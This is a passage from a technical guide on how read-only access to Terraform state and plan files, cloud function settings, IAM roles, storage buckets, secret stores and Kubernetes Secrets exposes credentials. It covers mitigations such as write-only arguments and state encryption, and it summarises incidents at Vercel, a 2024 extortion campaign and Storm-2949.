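A key in a private repository that only trusted colleagues can read is harmless if every reader already has all the permissions the key grants. In the earlier notation, P(s) must lie inside G for each reader, which a reviewer can check. If five people run a company and all are administrators of its cloud account, an administrator's key in their repository gives none of them new access. The same is true of a key that opens only a test database the whole team uses.

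In most larger organisations, some people are trusted to read code but not to change customer records. A designer who needs the repository to update some icons has no reason to hold the deployment key stored in it. Even if the designer would never use the key, an intruder who takes over the designer's account might, as intruders did with engineers' accounts at Uber.

Programs can have read access too, which teams easily forget. Travis CI's current connection to GitHub requests permission to read code because the service needs it to run tests. Heroku's own source code was in an archived repository, but an outside service probably still had access to it. The five administrators would fail the test if they connected such a service, because it would then have a route to their cloud account that they never meant to give it.

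A consultancy's repository also puts its customers at risk, though they do not choose who can read it. Red Hat's customers could decide whether to trust Red Hat, but they had no say in who could open its GitLab instance or how Red Hat secured it.

A company may trust an employee less after they leave, but a static key they could read keeps working until someone replaces it. Closing their GitHub account doesn't remove the clone on their old laptop, which can still contain keys from the repository's history. To stop relying on the former employee's trustworthiness, the company has to replace every key they could have read, including keys deleted from the code before they joined.

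## Terraform state as a store of credentials

In the worked example, one Terraform state file that the review account could read contained a database password and an administrator's access key. Terraform had written both there automatically as part of its normal work. A team can therefore keep every secret out of its repositories and still have most of them in a state file.

### Why Terraform needs the file

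Terraform creates and changes cloud resources, such as servers, databases and user accounts, to match a written description called the configuration. Engineers usually keep the configuration in a repository as text files. Terraform sends requests through plug-ins called providers, typically one for each cloud platform or service. OpenTofu, an open-source project that split off from Terraform in 2023, works in much the same way.

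A Terraform run has two stages. In the plan stage, Terraform lists the changes needed to make the real resources match the configuration. In the apply stage, it makes those changes. If an engineer increases a database's storage in the configuration from 20 to 50 gigabytes, the plan should list that one change.

Terraform has to match each database in the configuration to a real one before it can compare them. The state file links the engineer's name for the database, such as "customers", to its AWS ID. HashiCorp, which makes Terraform, explains in *Purpose of Terraform State* that early prototypes used labels on the resources instead of a state file, which failed because some resources and some cloud providers don't support labels. The state file also records which resources depend on each other, so if an engineer deletes a server and its network from the configuration, Terraform can still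 remove them in the right order.

The state file also contains a copy of every resource's attributes (its settings and other properties). HashiCorp calls this the most optional part of the state and says it is there for speed, because querying a cloud service about each resource takes hundreds of milliseconds and cloud companies limit how many requests a customer can send. Terraform also uses the copy to detect when an engineer changes a password in the configuration. A database service generally doesn't return its password, so Terraform has to compare the new password with the old one in the state file.

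An abbreviated state file for the company in the worked example might look like this, with invented values:

```json
{
  "resources": [
    {
      "type": "aws_db_instance",
      "name": "customers",
      "attributes": {
        "address": "customers-db.example.com",
        "username": "app",
        "password": "blue-kettle-47-example"
      }
    },
    {
      "type": "aws_iam_access_key",
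      "name": "administrator",
      "attributes": {
        "id": "EXAMPLE-KEY-ID",
        "secret": "example-secret-value"
      }
    }
  ]
}
```

The file shows what each secret is for. The database entry, for example, gives the address, username and password together. Terraform updates the file whenever it changes the password, so the stored password is probably current unless someone has changed it by other means, whereas a key in an old commit may have stopped working years ago.

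### How secrets get in

The simplest way for a secret to enter the state file is through an argument, a value that an engineer gives Terraform for one of a resource's settings. When an engineer sets a new database's first password this way, Terraform records it with the other settings. Even a password passed in by a secure mechanism ends up in the state file in plain text, according to *A comprehensive guide to managing secrets in your Terraform code* by Gruntwork, a company that sells Terraform code.

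Other secrets don't exist until Terraform creates the resource. When it creates an AWS access key, AWS returns the secret half only once, so the provider saves it in the state file. In *Resource "aws_iam_access_key" stores access & secret key in .tfstate*, a 2016 mailing-list discussion, David Adams called this "poor behavior" and hoped for a way to exclude such values from the file. Terraform also saves the private key in the state file when it generates one for a web server's certificate.

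Terraform state can also contain secrets that come from a secret store. A configuration can include a data source, which looks something up instead of creating it. HashiCorp's *Terraform 1.10 improves handling secrets in state with ephemeral values* gives the example of fetching a secret this way and writing it to a resource's attribute, which leaves a copy in the state file. If the store allows three people to read a database password and the state bucket allows forty, all forty can read the password, even though the team moved it to a secret store as security guides recommend.

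Outputs are values that a configuration publishes for people or other projects to use, such as a server's address. HashiCorp's *Manage sensitive data in your configuration* shows an output that joins a database's username, password and address into one connection string. Terraform saves outputs in the state file, so the password appears there twice, once in the database's attributes and once in the string.

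### Saved plans

Terraform can save a plan to a file and apply it later. Automated systems often do this so that a person can approve the exact changes before Terraform makes them. The saved plan contains the full configuration, the values of the input variables (the values that engineers supply for a particular run) and all the values involved in the changes. HashiCorp's *terraform plan command* warns that the file stores sensitive data in clear text.

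HashiCorp's tutorial *Create a Terraform plan* shows how a saved plan file exposes secrets, using a variable called "secret_key" whose value is TOPSECRET. The engineer marks the variable as sensitive, so the plan on the screen shows only "sensitive value". But the saved file contains TOPSECRET in its list of variables and again in the new settings of the resource that uses it. The file also contains the state from before the run, so anyone who can read it can read the secrets in that state without access to the state bucket.

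The credential that Terraform itself uses to sign in to the cloud platform can stay out of this file. HashiCorp recommends supplying it through an environment variable, a value set in the system that runs Terraform, because Terraform doesn't copy environment variables into the plan.

An automated system has to store the plan between the plan and apply stages. HashiCorp's *Running Terraform in automation* recommends archiving the whole working directory after the plan stage and mentions build artifacts, files that a build system keeps from one job for later use, as a common choice. Everyone who can download the artifact gets the secrets in it. The user gidesh described such a case on HashiCorp's forum in *Terraform plan file contains sensitive keys*. The user's organisation created Google Cloud service accounts and their keys with Terraform, and passed the plan, which contained the keys, from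 one GitLab job to the next as an artifact that everyone in the organisation could open.

The Terraform maintainer who replied confirmed that a saved plan includes all the information Terraform has at that point. The maintainer thought gidesh's idea of encrypting the file between jobs was plausible, but cautioned that build systems run a lot of outside code, and that malicious code in one job might be able to use the same decryption permission as the trusted jobs. Encryption would help most if only the job that applies the plan could decrypt it.

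### What marking a value "sensitive" does

Marking a value as "sensitive" only controls what Terraform displays, and the real value still goes into the state and plan files. HashiCorp introduced the marking in version 0.14, with an announcement titled *Terraform 0.14 Adds the Ability to Redact Sensitive Values in Console Output*. On the screen and in its logs, Terraform replaces the value and anything calculated from it, such as a connection string, with a placeholder. This is useful because many people can read the logs of a build job.

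Providers can also mark an attribute as sensitive, so engineers don't have to remember to do it themselves. HashiCorp's *Handling sensitive values in state*, written for provider developers, warns that marking an attribute this way doesn't encrypt or obscure its value in the state.

Marking an output as sensitive does not always keep Terraform from displaying it. Terraform prints the value in full if the user asks for it in raw or machine-readable form. According to OpenTofu, the marking is also lost when a project reads outputs from another project's state, so the second project may print a value that the first one hid.

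HCP Terraform, HashiCorp's hosted service, stores the variables for a team's runs. Marking a variable as sensitive there protects it more than the same label does in Terraform configuration, because no user, not even an administrator, can view the value after saving it. But if Terraform passes that variable to a database as an ordinary password argument, the password appears in the state file, where any user with read access can see it.

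### Who can read it

By default, Terraform keeps the state in a plain-text file in the folder where the engineer runs it, so an engineer who commits the whole folder commits the state too. Teams usually need a shared copy, because two engineers with different copies could make conflicting changes. They keep it in a remote store called a backend, which is often a storage bucket.

Anyone who can read a bucket of Terraform state files can read the secrets in every project's state stored there. HashiCorp advises teams to encrypt the stored state, but this makes no difference to those readers if the bucket decrypts files for them automatically. HashiCorp also recommends limiting who can read the state and logging each access, and both measures do affect readers.

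A bucket may also contain earlier versions of the state file, which teams often keep so that they can recover from a damaged state. AWS has a separate permission for reading old versions, but a general read-only policy usually includes it. In a bucket with two years of versions, a reader can find passwords for databases that are no longer in the state file, and some of those databases may still exist.

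AWS's *Protecting sensitive data in the Terraform state file* warns, as HashiCorp does, that secrets are visible in the file in plain text. These warnings are good evidence of what someone with read access would find, but not of how often organisations give too many people that access. Excessive access is harder to measure than exposure in public repositories because researchers can't look inside a company's private buckets.

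### Why a job that only plans needs the whole file

Many companies have an automated job that runs a plan whenever someone proposes a change to the configuration, so that reviewers can see its effect before approving it. The job changes nothing, so an administrator might reasonably give its account read-only access to the cloud. But Terraform compares the configuration with the state to produce a plan, so the account also has to read the state file. Because the file is a single object, the job has to fetch all of it. In the worked example, the account would receive the administrator's access key every time someone proposed a change, even one that only corrected a typing error.

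HashiCorp's hosted service also lets people who can't make changes read the state. Each project has a workspace with its own state, and administrators give teams one of four standard roles: Read, Plan, Write or Admin. According to HashiCorp's *Workspace permissions*, the Read role is for people who need to see the status of the infrastructure but aren't responsible for maintaining it, and the Plan role is for people who may propose changes that someone else has to approve. Both roles include permission to read the complete state. A manager with the Read role can't start a plan but can download every password in the state file.

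### Sharing one value between projects

Large companies usually split their infrastructure into several projects that need information from each other. For example, an application team may need the ID of an internal network that a network team manages. The network team publishes the ID as an output, and the application team's configuration reads it with a data source made for this purpose.

The `terraform_remote_state` data source gives the application team's configuration only the network team's outputs, but it downloads the network team's whole state to get them. HashiCorp's *The terraform_remote_state Data Source* explains that anyone with enough access to read the outputs this way can also fetch the rest of the file directly. If that file contains the private key for a remote-login server, the application team can read it. HashiCorp tells users not to use this data source if any resource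 in the project involves sensitive data.

The hosted service offers a narrower permission, "Read outputs only", which lets a team see only the published values. All four standard roles grant more than this, so an administrator has to create a custom role. HashiCorp also provides a newer data source that fetches outputs without access to the full state, and recommends it over the older one. HashiCorp's permissions page lists "Read outputs only" as a requirement for the older data source too, but that data source reads the whole snapshot, so an administrator who wants to keep the two teams apart should use the newer one.

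Restricting a role may not have the intended effect, because HashiCorp's permissions add up across the organisation, the project and the workspace, and the most permissive one applies. The support article *Restricting State Access Not Working Due to Additive Effective Permissions* describes users who could still download state files after an administrator had set their state access to "No access". In its example, the team also had permission to manage all workspaces in the organisation, which overrode the restriction.

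Workspaces can also read each other's state. HashiCorp added a setting to control which workspaces may do so, and *Announcing Controlled Remote State Access for Terraform Cloud and Enterprise* credits two outside security researchers, Francisco Oca and Mike Ruth, with helping to shape it.

A team that doesn't use the hosted service can publish the shared value somewhere else. For example, the network team could save the network's ID in a small configuration store that the application team may read, and keep the state file to itself. This takes a little more work than an output, but it separates permission to read the ID from permission to read the state, and programs other than Terraform can read the ID too.

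### Keeping the value out of the file

For years, users had few good ways to protect the secrets in Terraform state. Some providers encrypted individual values with the user's own key before saving them. HashiCorp later discouraged this, partly because other resources couldn't reliably use the encrypted values. It argued that backends which encrypt the whole state at rest had solved the original problem of plain-text state on the computers that ran Terraform. That problem did not include how many people could read the backend. Gruntwork's guide noted that the issue had been open for more than six years with no clear plans for a proper solution.

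*Secrets in Terraform State* (Fee, 2026), a guide from a company that sells a Terraform hosting service, attributes the solution to two releases. One of them, Terraform 1.10, introduced ephemeral values in November 2024. Terraform uses these values during a run and then discards them without saving them in the state or plan. For example, an ephemeral resource can fetch a password from a secret store or request a temporary token.

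In Terraform 1.10, engineers could use ephemeral values in only a few places, mainly to sign in to a provider or to pass information to other ephemeral parts of the configuration. They couldn't use one to set a database password, because the password was an ordinary attribute, and Terraform saved all ordinary attributes. Terraform 1.11, released in February 2025, removed this limit by adding write-only arguments. The provider sends a write-only value to the cloud service, and Terraform doesn't save it.

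HashiCorp's *Use write-only arguments* combines the two features to create a database whose password never enters the state file:

| Step | What Terraform does | What it saves in the state file |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Generates a random password as an ephemeral value | Nothing |
| 2 | Saves the password in the secret store through a write-only argument | The name of the store's entry and a version number |
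| 3 | Reads the password back from the secret store as an ephemeral value | Nothing |
| 4 | Creates the database, with the password as a write-only argument | The database's other attributes and a version number |

The password has to be saved in the secret store because Terraform doesn't keep it after the run, and the application still needs it to connect to the database. Terraform also generates a new random password in every plan and every apply. It has no record of the old password to compare with the new one, so the provider sends a new password only when an engineer raises the version number in the configuration. The version numbers for the store and the database should change together, or the two could end up with different passwords.

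Write-only arguments work well for passwords that Terraform sends, if the provider supports them. HashiCorp's *Terraform 1.11 brings ephemeral values to managed resources with write-only arguments* listed supported arguments for common databases and secret stores on AWS, Azure and Google Cloud, and for Kubernetes, a system for running programs on many machines. HashiCorp acknowledged that a full solution would require every provider to handle credentials this way. A company that uses Terraform with a smaller service may have to wait for that service's provider to add support.

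Write-only arguments protect only secrets that Terraform sends. They can't help with an AWS access key, because AWS generates the key and sends it back to Terraform. The alternative is an ephemeral resource that requests a short-lived credential when Terraform needs one, which often means changing how the program that used the key signs in. Updating to Terraform 1.11 without changing anything else leaves the same secrets in the state.

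A secret passed to a write-only argument can still be saved elsewhere. The argument accepts ordinary values, so an engineer can type a password directly into the configuration. Terraform then leaves the password out of the state file, but it is still in the repository and in any saved plan, because the plan includes the configuration. If the engineer supplies the password through a variable instead, the plan's list of variables will contain it unless the variable is ephemeral.

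Terraform allows ephemeral outputs between the modules of one project, but not among the outputs that the project publishes to others. To keep a database's connection string out of state, a team that has been sharing it as an output must use a secret store instead.

The account that runs the plan can still get the password. HashiCorp's *Ephemeral values in Terraform* explains that Terraform reads ephemeral resources during both the plan and apply stages, and waits until the apply stage only if a resource depends on something that doesn't exist yet. After the database's first run, the secret store's entry exists, so a job that only plans reads the password from the store each time, and its account needs permission to do so. This is still an improvement because people who can read only the state bucket no longer get the password, and the store can log each time the job reads it.

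### Encrypting the whole file

OpenTofu 1.7 instead introduced encryption for the entire state or plan file, including keys that a service returned at creation, without needing provider support. OpenTofu encrypts the file before saving it to the backend, whereas a bucket's own encryption happens after the file arrives. Someone who can read the bucket but doesn't have the encryption key gets only encrypted text.

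Users have two main options for the encryption key: a passphrase or a key management service. OpenTofu derives the key from a passphrase using many rounds of calculation (600,000 by default) to slow down guessing, but an attacker who copies the file can still keep guessing offline indefinitely. A key management service holds the key and controls who can use it. This is generally better for a team, because an administrator can withdraw one person's access without changing a shared passphrase, and the service can log each use.

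OpenTofu's *State and Plan Encryption* includes a sample configuration that sets the passphrase as a variable's default value, with a comment to change it. An engineer might put a real passphrase in the same place and commit the file. Anyone who can read both the repository and the state bucket could then decrypt the state.

According to OpenTofu, encryption can't protect secrets in the state from the person running the program, because the program has to decrypt the state to compare it with the configuration. An engineer who runs plans on a laptop therefore needs the key and can read everything in the state. When more than a few people need access to a project, OpenTofu suggests running production plans and applies only in an automated system. Engineers can then see the results without the key, but the automated system becomes a valuable target for attackers.

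Encryption also doesn't narrow what projects share with each other. To read the network team's outputs from an encrypted state, the application team needs the key, which decrypts the whole file. Encryption adds another risk, because nobody can recover the state if the team loses the key.

HashiCorp has a similar feature for its hosted service, but only for customers on its Premium tier. *HCP Terraform introduces Hold Your Own Key (HYOK)* describes how the customer's own system encrypts the state and plan with a key that the customer controls before uploading them. The system also uploads a second copy with the sensitive values removed. Most people who look at state want to know which resources exist and how they are set up, and they can see this in the second copy without seeing the passwords. OpenTofu's encryption doesn't provide such a copy. The second copy could still contain a password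 that a developer forgot to mark as sensitive.

### Secrets in older copies

Neither write-only arguments nor encryption changes the copies of the state that already exist. After a team switches to write-only arguments, the next version of the state file won't contain the password, but older versions still will. OpenTofu refuses by default to read an unencrypted state once encryption is on, so the team has to allow it temporarily for the first run. That run saves an encrypted version, but the older plain-text versions stay in the bucket, along with any saved plans, backups and copies on engineers' laptops.

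As with a key in Git's history, the reliable fix is to replace the secret. A team switching to write-only arguments can do this by generating a new password instead of moving the old one to the secret store. Access keys need to be replaced separately, and the team should do this after turning on encryption, since Terraform or OpenTofu would otherwise save the new key in plain text next to the old one.

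### Pulumi and CloudFormation

Pulumi and CloudFormation handle this differently from Terraform. Pulumi, which lets engineers describe infrastructure in ordinary programming languages, also keeps a state file, but it encrypts values marked as secret and any values calculated from them, so someone can read the file without seeing them. A value that nobody marked is stored in plain text, and a person who runs Pulumi for the project still needs to be able to decrypt the secrets. CloudFormation is AWS's own tool, and AWS keeps the record of resources itself, so customers have no state file to protect. They can still expose secrets through the settings that AWS displays. A customer can have AWS mask an input value with asterisks, but the value remains readable if the template (CloudFormation's name for the configuration) copies it into an output. AWS recommends putting a reference to a secret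 store in the template instead, so that CloudFormation looks up the password only when it creates or updates the resource.

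## Function settings, storage buckets and secret stores

A team can keep a database password out of its code and its Terraform state and still expose it in the settings of the program that uses it. Whether a read-only account can see it there depends on the cloud platform, the service and sometimes the encryption key. Cloud companies define read access separately for each service, so two permissions that sound like "read" can give access to very different data.

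### What a function's settings contain

A cloud function, such as one on AWS Lambda, is a small program that a cloud company runs on request, so the customer doesn't have to manage a server. The same code often runs in both a test system and a live one, so developers put the values that differ, such as the database's address, in environment variables, which Lambda passes to the program when it starts. The database password also differs, so it often ends up there too.

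The variables are part of the function's configuration, as AWS's *Environment* (2025) explains, along with settings such as its memory limit. Someone who asks AWS to describe a function gets the whole configuration. For an invented function that sends invoices, an abbreviated answer might look like this:

```json
{
  "FunctionName": "send-invoices",
  "MemorySize": 256,
  "Timeout": 30,
  "Environment": {
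    "Variables": {
      "DB_ADDRESS": "customers-db.example.com",
      "DB_USER": "invoices",
      "DB_PASSWORD": "green-ladder-12-example"
    }
  }
}
```

AWS grants or denies access to a function's whole configuration, so a colleague who only wants to know the memory limit also receives any password stored in the function's variables. Permission to list the account's functions has the same effect, because the list includes each function's variables. Both are metadata reads, which administrators tend to approve more readily than access to files.

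When a developer publishes a version of a function, AWS freezes its code and settings together. If the developer later removes a password from the current settings, versions published earlier still contain it until someone deletes them, as old commits do in Git.

AWS omits the values of a function's environment variables from its activity log, according to AWS's *EnvironmentResponse*, so people who read the log don't see passwords stored in those variables. The log records that someone read the configuration, but the entry is the same whether that person wanted the memory limit or a password.

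### What a customer's own encryption key changes

AWS always encrypts Lambda environment variables at rest. By default, it uses a key that it manages for the customer, and users need no permission for that key, according to AWS's *Securing Lambda environment variables*. With this key, AWS decrypts the variables automatically, so anyone who can read the function's configuration can see them in clear text.

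If a customer chooses its own key instead, only users with permission to decrypt with that key can see the variables. Other users can still read the rest of the configuration, and even manage the function, but AWS shows them an error message in place of the variables. An administrator can also forbid one user, such as an outside auditor, to decrypt with the default key. This is a quick way to hide the variables from that user without changing the functions.

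The function still receives the password in plaintext. AWS's *How do I hide my Lambda function's environment variables and unencrypted text* warns that a customer-managed key hides the values only in the Lambda console and API. Someone who can change the code can make the function reveal the password, and someone who can read the logs will see it if the function prints it. Read-only accounts can't change code, but many can read logs.

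AWS recommends storing database passwords in Secrets Manager, its secret store, rather than in environment variables. The function's environment variable then contains only the secret's name, and the function fetches the password when it runs. Someone who reads the function's settings can see where the password is stored but needs a separate permission to read it.

Much as with Lambda's default, Google Cloud's general Viewer role lets a person see a function's ordinary variables. If a developer instead links a variable to an entry in Google's Secret Manager, the settings show only the entry's name and version.

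On Azure, seeing a function's settings requires a permission that Microsoft classes as an action and leaves out of its Reader role. A Reader can see that the function exists and where it runs, but not its variables. This default is safer than AWS's because it doesn't depend on each team choosing the right encryption key. But Microsoft doesn't apply it to Azure Container Instances, which runs packaged programs. There, anyone who can read a container's properties can see its variables unless the developer marks them as secure.

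### Vercel's sensitive and ordinary variables

Vercel hosts websites and web applications. Its customers store settings in environment variables, which can include database passwords and encryption keys (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Customers could mark a variable as "sensitive" so that Vercel would not show its value again, but Vercel could still decrypt and display every other variable.

In April 2026 an attacker read some of Vercel customers' non-sensitive environment variables. The attack began at Context.ai, a company whose AI tool a Vercel employee used. According to Vercel (2026), the attacker used Context.ai to take over the employee's Google account, and through it the employee's Vercel account. The attacker then moved through Vercel's internal systems, where they could list and decrypt the variables.

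Vercel's chief executive, Guillermo Rauch, said the company stores all customers' variables "fully encrypted at rest", according to SANS, a security training organisation. The encryption did not hinder the attacker, who had reached systems that could decrypt the variables.

"Non-sensitive" was a misleading name for these variables because it described how Vercel treated a value, and a customer who had never noticed the option could have a payment company's key under that label. Vercel told customers to assume that any API keys, tokens, database credentials and signing keys they had not marked as sensitive might have been exposed, and to replace those first. It also warned that deleting a project or an account would not be enough, because the stolen values might still work elsewhere.

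Terraform uses the same label for values that it only hides on the screen and in logs, so an engineer who uses both products could easily overestimate Terraform's protection.

Vercel first identified a limited group of affected customers, then found a few more accounts after searching its records of who had read variables. Without those records, it would have had to warn far more customers. Vercel's bulletin doesn't describe any use of the stolen values in customers' own systems, so it is better evidence of what readable settings expose than of the damage that follows. One customer, the software company Trunk, replaced every credential it had stored at Vercel, whether or not it had marked them as sensitive. Trunk's *Vercel April 2026 Security Incident* (2026) reports that Trunk found no sign of unauthorised access. Vercel closed the incident in October 2026 and now gives variables stronger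 protection by default.

### What ready-made read-only roles return

Administrators often assign a cloud provider's ready-made role because writing their own takes time and knowledge of many services. AWS says its ready-made policies don't grant least privilege. The table compares the usual read-only roles under the providers' default settings, with no extra permissions.

| Role | Function settings | Contents of stored files | Storage account keys | Values in secret stores |
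|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS ReadOnlyAccess | Yes | Yes | Not used on AWS | Secrets Manager: no. Parameter Store: yes |
| AWS ViewOnlyAccess | Yes, by listing functions | No | Not used on AWS | No |
| AWS SecurityAudit | Yes | No | Not used on AWS | No |
| Azure Reader | No | No | No | No |
| Azure Reader and Data Access | No | Yes, with the keys | Yes | No |
| Google Cloud Viewer | Yes | Yes, unless the bucket's policy prevents it | Not used on Google Cloud | No |

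ReadOnlyAccess is the broadest of the AWS roles. AWS warns that it includes access to stored data, such as files in S3 buckets and records in the DynamoDB database. AWS's *ReadOnlyAccess* allows every Lambda action whose name begins with "Get" or "List". It also allows the role to read logs and receive messages from queues, where programs sometimes put secrets.

AWS's two main places for storing passwords are Secrets Manager and Parameter Store. The ReadOnlyAccess policy lets a caller list and describe the entries in Secrets Manager but not fetch their values. In Parameter Store, which also holds ordinary settings, the policy allows every "Get" action, including the one that returns values. A team that puts its database password in Parameter Store, perhaps because it is cheaper, therefore makes the password readable to everyone with ReadOnlyAccess.

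Parameter Store can encrypt the password, but with the default key, anyone in the account who can read the entry can also decrypt it. A customer-managed key would stop a reader who has only this role, because ReadOnlyAccess doesn't include decrypt permission. The same is true of files in S3 and variables in Lambda.

AWS has clearly thought about passwords in some parts of the policy. For Lightsail, its simplified hosting service, it lists the permitted actions one by one and leaves out the action that returns a database's master password. The Lambda entry, by contrast, is a pattern that will cover any "Get" action AWS adds later.

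Replacing ReadOnlyAccess with ViewOnlyAccess or SecurityAudit protects files in storage buckets but does little to protect secrets in Lambda function settings. AWS recommends ViewOnlyAccess for people who should list and describe resources without reading data. It doesn't grant access to the files in a bucket, which removes a large share of what ReadOnlyAccess exposes. But AWS counts a function's variables as part of its description, so they remain visible. SecurityAudit is for people who check a company's compliance with security rules and need to see how its services are set up. An auditor with this role can't open a database backup in a bucket but can see the database's password if a developer typed it into a function's settings.

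Azure's Reader role exposes the least, because Microsoft separates permission to see a resource from permission to use the data in it. The similarly named Reader and Data Access role is much broader. It lets its holder fetch a storage account's static keys, which open all the data in the account. These keys allow writing as well as reading, so someone with this role can also change or delete the files. An administrator choosing from a list of role names could easily overlook this.

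People with Google's Viewer role on a project can usually open its stored files, because Google gives project viewers read access to the project's buckets by default. A team can remove that access from a bucket, so the same role may expose more data in one project than in another.

These roles also change. AWS created ReadOnlyAccess in February 2015 and had reached version 185 by May 2026, an average of more than one new version a month. Each new version applies automatically to every account that has the role, so an auditor's access can grow without anyone at the company changing anything, and a review based on last year's policy text may be wrong.

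### Whole buckets and single folders

AWS also offers *AmazonS3ReadOnlyAccess*, a policy that limits the holder to S3 but covers every bucket in the account. Someone given this policy to read one monthly report can read every file in those buckets, except files protected by bucket policies or encryption keys.

Suppose a company has one bucket with folders for reports, logs, backups and Terraform state, and a financial analyst needs the reports. An administrator could write a rule for that folder alone:

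```json
{
  "Effect": "Allow",
  "Action": "s3:GetObject",
  "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::example-company-data/reports/*"
}
```

Without `reports/` in the last line, the rule would cover the whole bucket, and the analyst could read the database password and the administrator's access key in the state file. The analyst's daily work would not change, so nobody would have a reason to question the broader rule.

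Backups can expose at least as much. A backup of a server's disk contains its configuration files and often its private keys. A database backup contains every table, and an analyst can read it without the database's password. Some applications store tokens for other services in their databases, as Heroku did with its customers' GitHub tokens. Anyone who can read such a backup may be able to use those tokens while they remain valid.

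Logs are less predictable. A web server may record the full address of every request, and some applications put tokens in those addresses. A developer debugging a program may make it print all its settings for an afternoon and forget that the logging system copies everything to a bucket, where the settings may stay for years.

Teams also save settings in buckets deliberately. AWS's container service, ECS, can load a program's environment variables from a file in S3 when the program starts. Developers then don't have to type the variables into the service's settings, but anyone who can read the file can see them.

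A rule for one folder works only if people save files in the right folder. If a colleague saves a database export under `reports/`, the analyst can read it. Separate buckets are easier to review because an administrator can see who has access to the backup bucket without working out which folders each rule covers. A separate decrypt permission would also protect the backups if someone granted read access to the whole bucket by mistake.

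### Settings files on public web servers, 2024

Developers often keep environment variables in a text file named `.env` next to the program's code. If they copy the whole folder to a badly configured web server, the server sends the file to any visitor who requests it. In August 2024, Unit 42, a research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, published *Leaked Environment Variables Allow Large-Scale Extortion Operation in Cloud Environments*. The report describes how attackers who had collected such files from many organisations used the AWS access keys in them.

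The first key the team traced did not have administrator rights, but its holder could create roles and attach policies to them. The attackers created a role, gave it administrator access and used it to set up their own Lambda functions in the victim's account. These functions searched the internet for more exposed files. The attackers also tried to start servers, probably to mine cryptocurrency, but the stolen key lacked the permissions. They copied data from the victims' buckets and left ransom notes there.

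Here a public file contained a key that could change permissions, so the calculation of reachable access is incomplete. If the company had removed the key's right to create roles, the attackers would have been limited to what the key could already do. Unit 42 blamed the combination of exposed files, long-lived keys and excessive permissions, and fixing any one of them would have been worthwhile.

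The campaign targeted 110,000 domains and gathered more than 90,000 distinct variables, of which 7,000 belonged to cloud services. The report doesn't include how many of the keys still worked or how many organisations lost data. According to Help Net Security's *Hide yo environment files!*, the researchers could see the collection because the attackers had left their own bucket open to the public.

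### Secret stores

Programs need read access to a secret store to fetch their passwords. Restricting callers to read-only access does little to limit the harm they could do, so what matters is which secrets each caller can read.

In the invoice example, the function needs one database password. If its identity can read only that secret, someone who takes over the function gains access to that database. If it can read every secret in the store, the intruder may also gain access to the payment system, the email service and the administrator's account. An overly broad grant can go unnoticed for years because the function sends invoices equally well either way.

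Broad grants are convenient because nobody has to update them when a program needs another password. But they also cover secrets added later, so a developer who saves a new production key gives every program with such a grant access to it, probably without knowing which programs those are.

Many teams compromise by granting access to all secrets whose names match a pattern, such as everything that begins with "invoices/". This works if people name secrets consistently, but a pattern can also match secrets it wasn't meant to. AWS adds a hyphen and six random characters to each secret's identifier, so administrators often end a rule with an asterisk to match them. The rule `billing-*` matches the secret named "billing", but also one named "billing-admin". Replacing the asterisk with six question marks avoids this mistake, because each question mark matches exactly one character.

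Google's Secret Manager lets an administrator grant access to one secret or to a whole project, including any secrets the team adds later. The older permission system in Azure's Key Vault could only grant access to all the secrets in a vault. The newer one can grant access to a single secret, although Microsoft generally recommends a separate vault for each application and environment. With one vault per application, access to a whole vault does less harm because the vault contains only what that application needs.

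On all three platforms, permission to list a store's entries is much weaker than permission to read their values. An intruder can use the listed names to decide which secrets are worth pursuing, but the names don't extend the access the intruder can reach.

Unlike a settings page or a file, a secret store can record each time a caller fetches a particular secret. An investigator can then tell which passwords an intruder read and replace those first. The record doesn't show what the caller did with a password afterward. A program that signs in with its own identity doesn't need a stored key or password.

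### Why listing Kubernetes Secrets reveals them

Kubernetes stores passwords in objects called Secrets, and it has separate permissions for getting one object and listing all objects of a type. Listing Secrets returns the complete objects, including their values, whereas an administrator used to AWS would expect only names. An account that may list Secrets but not get them can therefore read every password in its namespace, the part of the system a team uses for its own programs. If the permission covers the whole system, the account can read the passwords in every namespace.

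When Kubernetes lists objects of any kind, it includes each one in full. A list of running programs contains each program's full description, and a list of Secrets contains each Secret's full contents. The permission to "watch" Secrets, which monitoring tools use to learn about changes, also gives access to the full contents.

The values look scrambled because Kubernetes encodes them in base64, a way of writing data as plain letters and digits. Anyone can reverse base64 without a key. Kubernetes also stores Secrets unencrypted in its database unless an administrator has turned encryption on, so a copy of that database exposes them all.

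To give a program one password, an administrator should grant permission to `get` that Secret by name and leave out `list` and `watch`. Some monitoring tools request permission to list every type of object, but an administrator can usually exclude Secrets without breaking the tools. A tool that counts running programs, for example, doesn't need passwords.

The Kubernetes developers left Secrets out of the built-in "view" role because a Secret may contain a service account's credentials, which would let anyone who read it act as that account. The calculation of reachable access uses the same reasoning.

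The view role can still expose a password that a developer typed directly into a program's description instead of storing it in a Secret. Anyone who can also start programs in a namespace can get around the restriction on reading its Secrets by starting a program that receives them.

### The Storm-2949 attack, 2026

In May 2026, Microsoft described an attack on one organisation's Azure systems by a group it tracks as Storm-2949. The attackers probably posed as IT support and persuaded employees to approve sign-in prompts during a password reset, which let them take over several accounts. Some of those accounts had powerful Azure roles, so the attackers had more than read-only access. The attack still shows what settings and vaults can contain, and how much further an intruder can go after reading them.

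The attackers wanted to get into a production web application, but network restrictions probably blocked their first attempts. They broke into several smaller applications nearby by fetching their publishing profiles, which developers use to upload code and which often contain login details. Microsoft classes fetching a profile as an action, so the plain Reader role doesn't allow it. Breaking into the smaller applications did not get the attackers into the main one.

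One of the stolen accounts had the Owner role on a Key Vault. Within four minutes, the attackers had changed the vault's access settings and read dozens of secrets, including database connection strings. Microsoft believes the secrets also included the credentials for the production application. The attackers signed in to the application, changed its password to keep control of it, and began copying its data. They also changed a database's firewall rules and used credentials from the vault to access it.

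An access review would have listed the stolen account as the owner of one vault. The account could also reach the production application and the database, because the organisation kept the credentials for both in that vault. If the credentials had been in separate vaults and the account had owned only one, the attackers might have reached only the application or only the database. They had to change the access settings because Azure separates permission to manage a vault from permission to read its secrets. The separation didn't stop them, since an owner can grant the missing permission, but the change should appear in the activity log.

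The attackers called an operation that returns working static keys for storage accounts, although its name begins with "list" and so sounds like a metadata read. They used the keys to download large amounts of data over several days.

On one of the organisation's virtual machines, the attackers also ran a script that tried to read the same vault with the machine's own identity. The script got nothing because that identity had no permission to read the vault.

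## How many secrets are exposed and how many still work

The attackers Microsoft tracks as Storm-2949 read dozens of secrets in one organisation's vault, but one attack isn't enough to estimate how often someone with ordinary read access would come across a working key. Several security companies and a few academic teams have tried to measure this. Their totals range from about a thousand secrets to tens of millions, mostly because they searched different places and counted different things.

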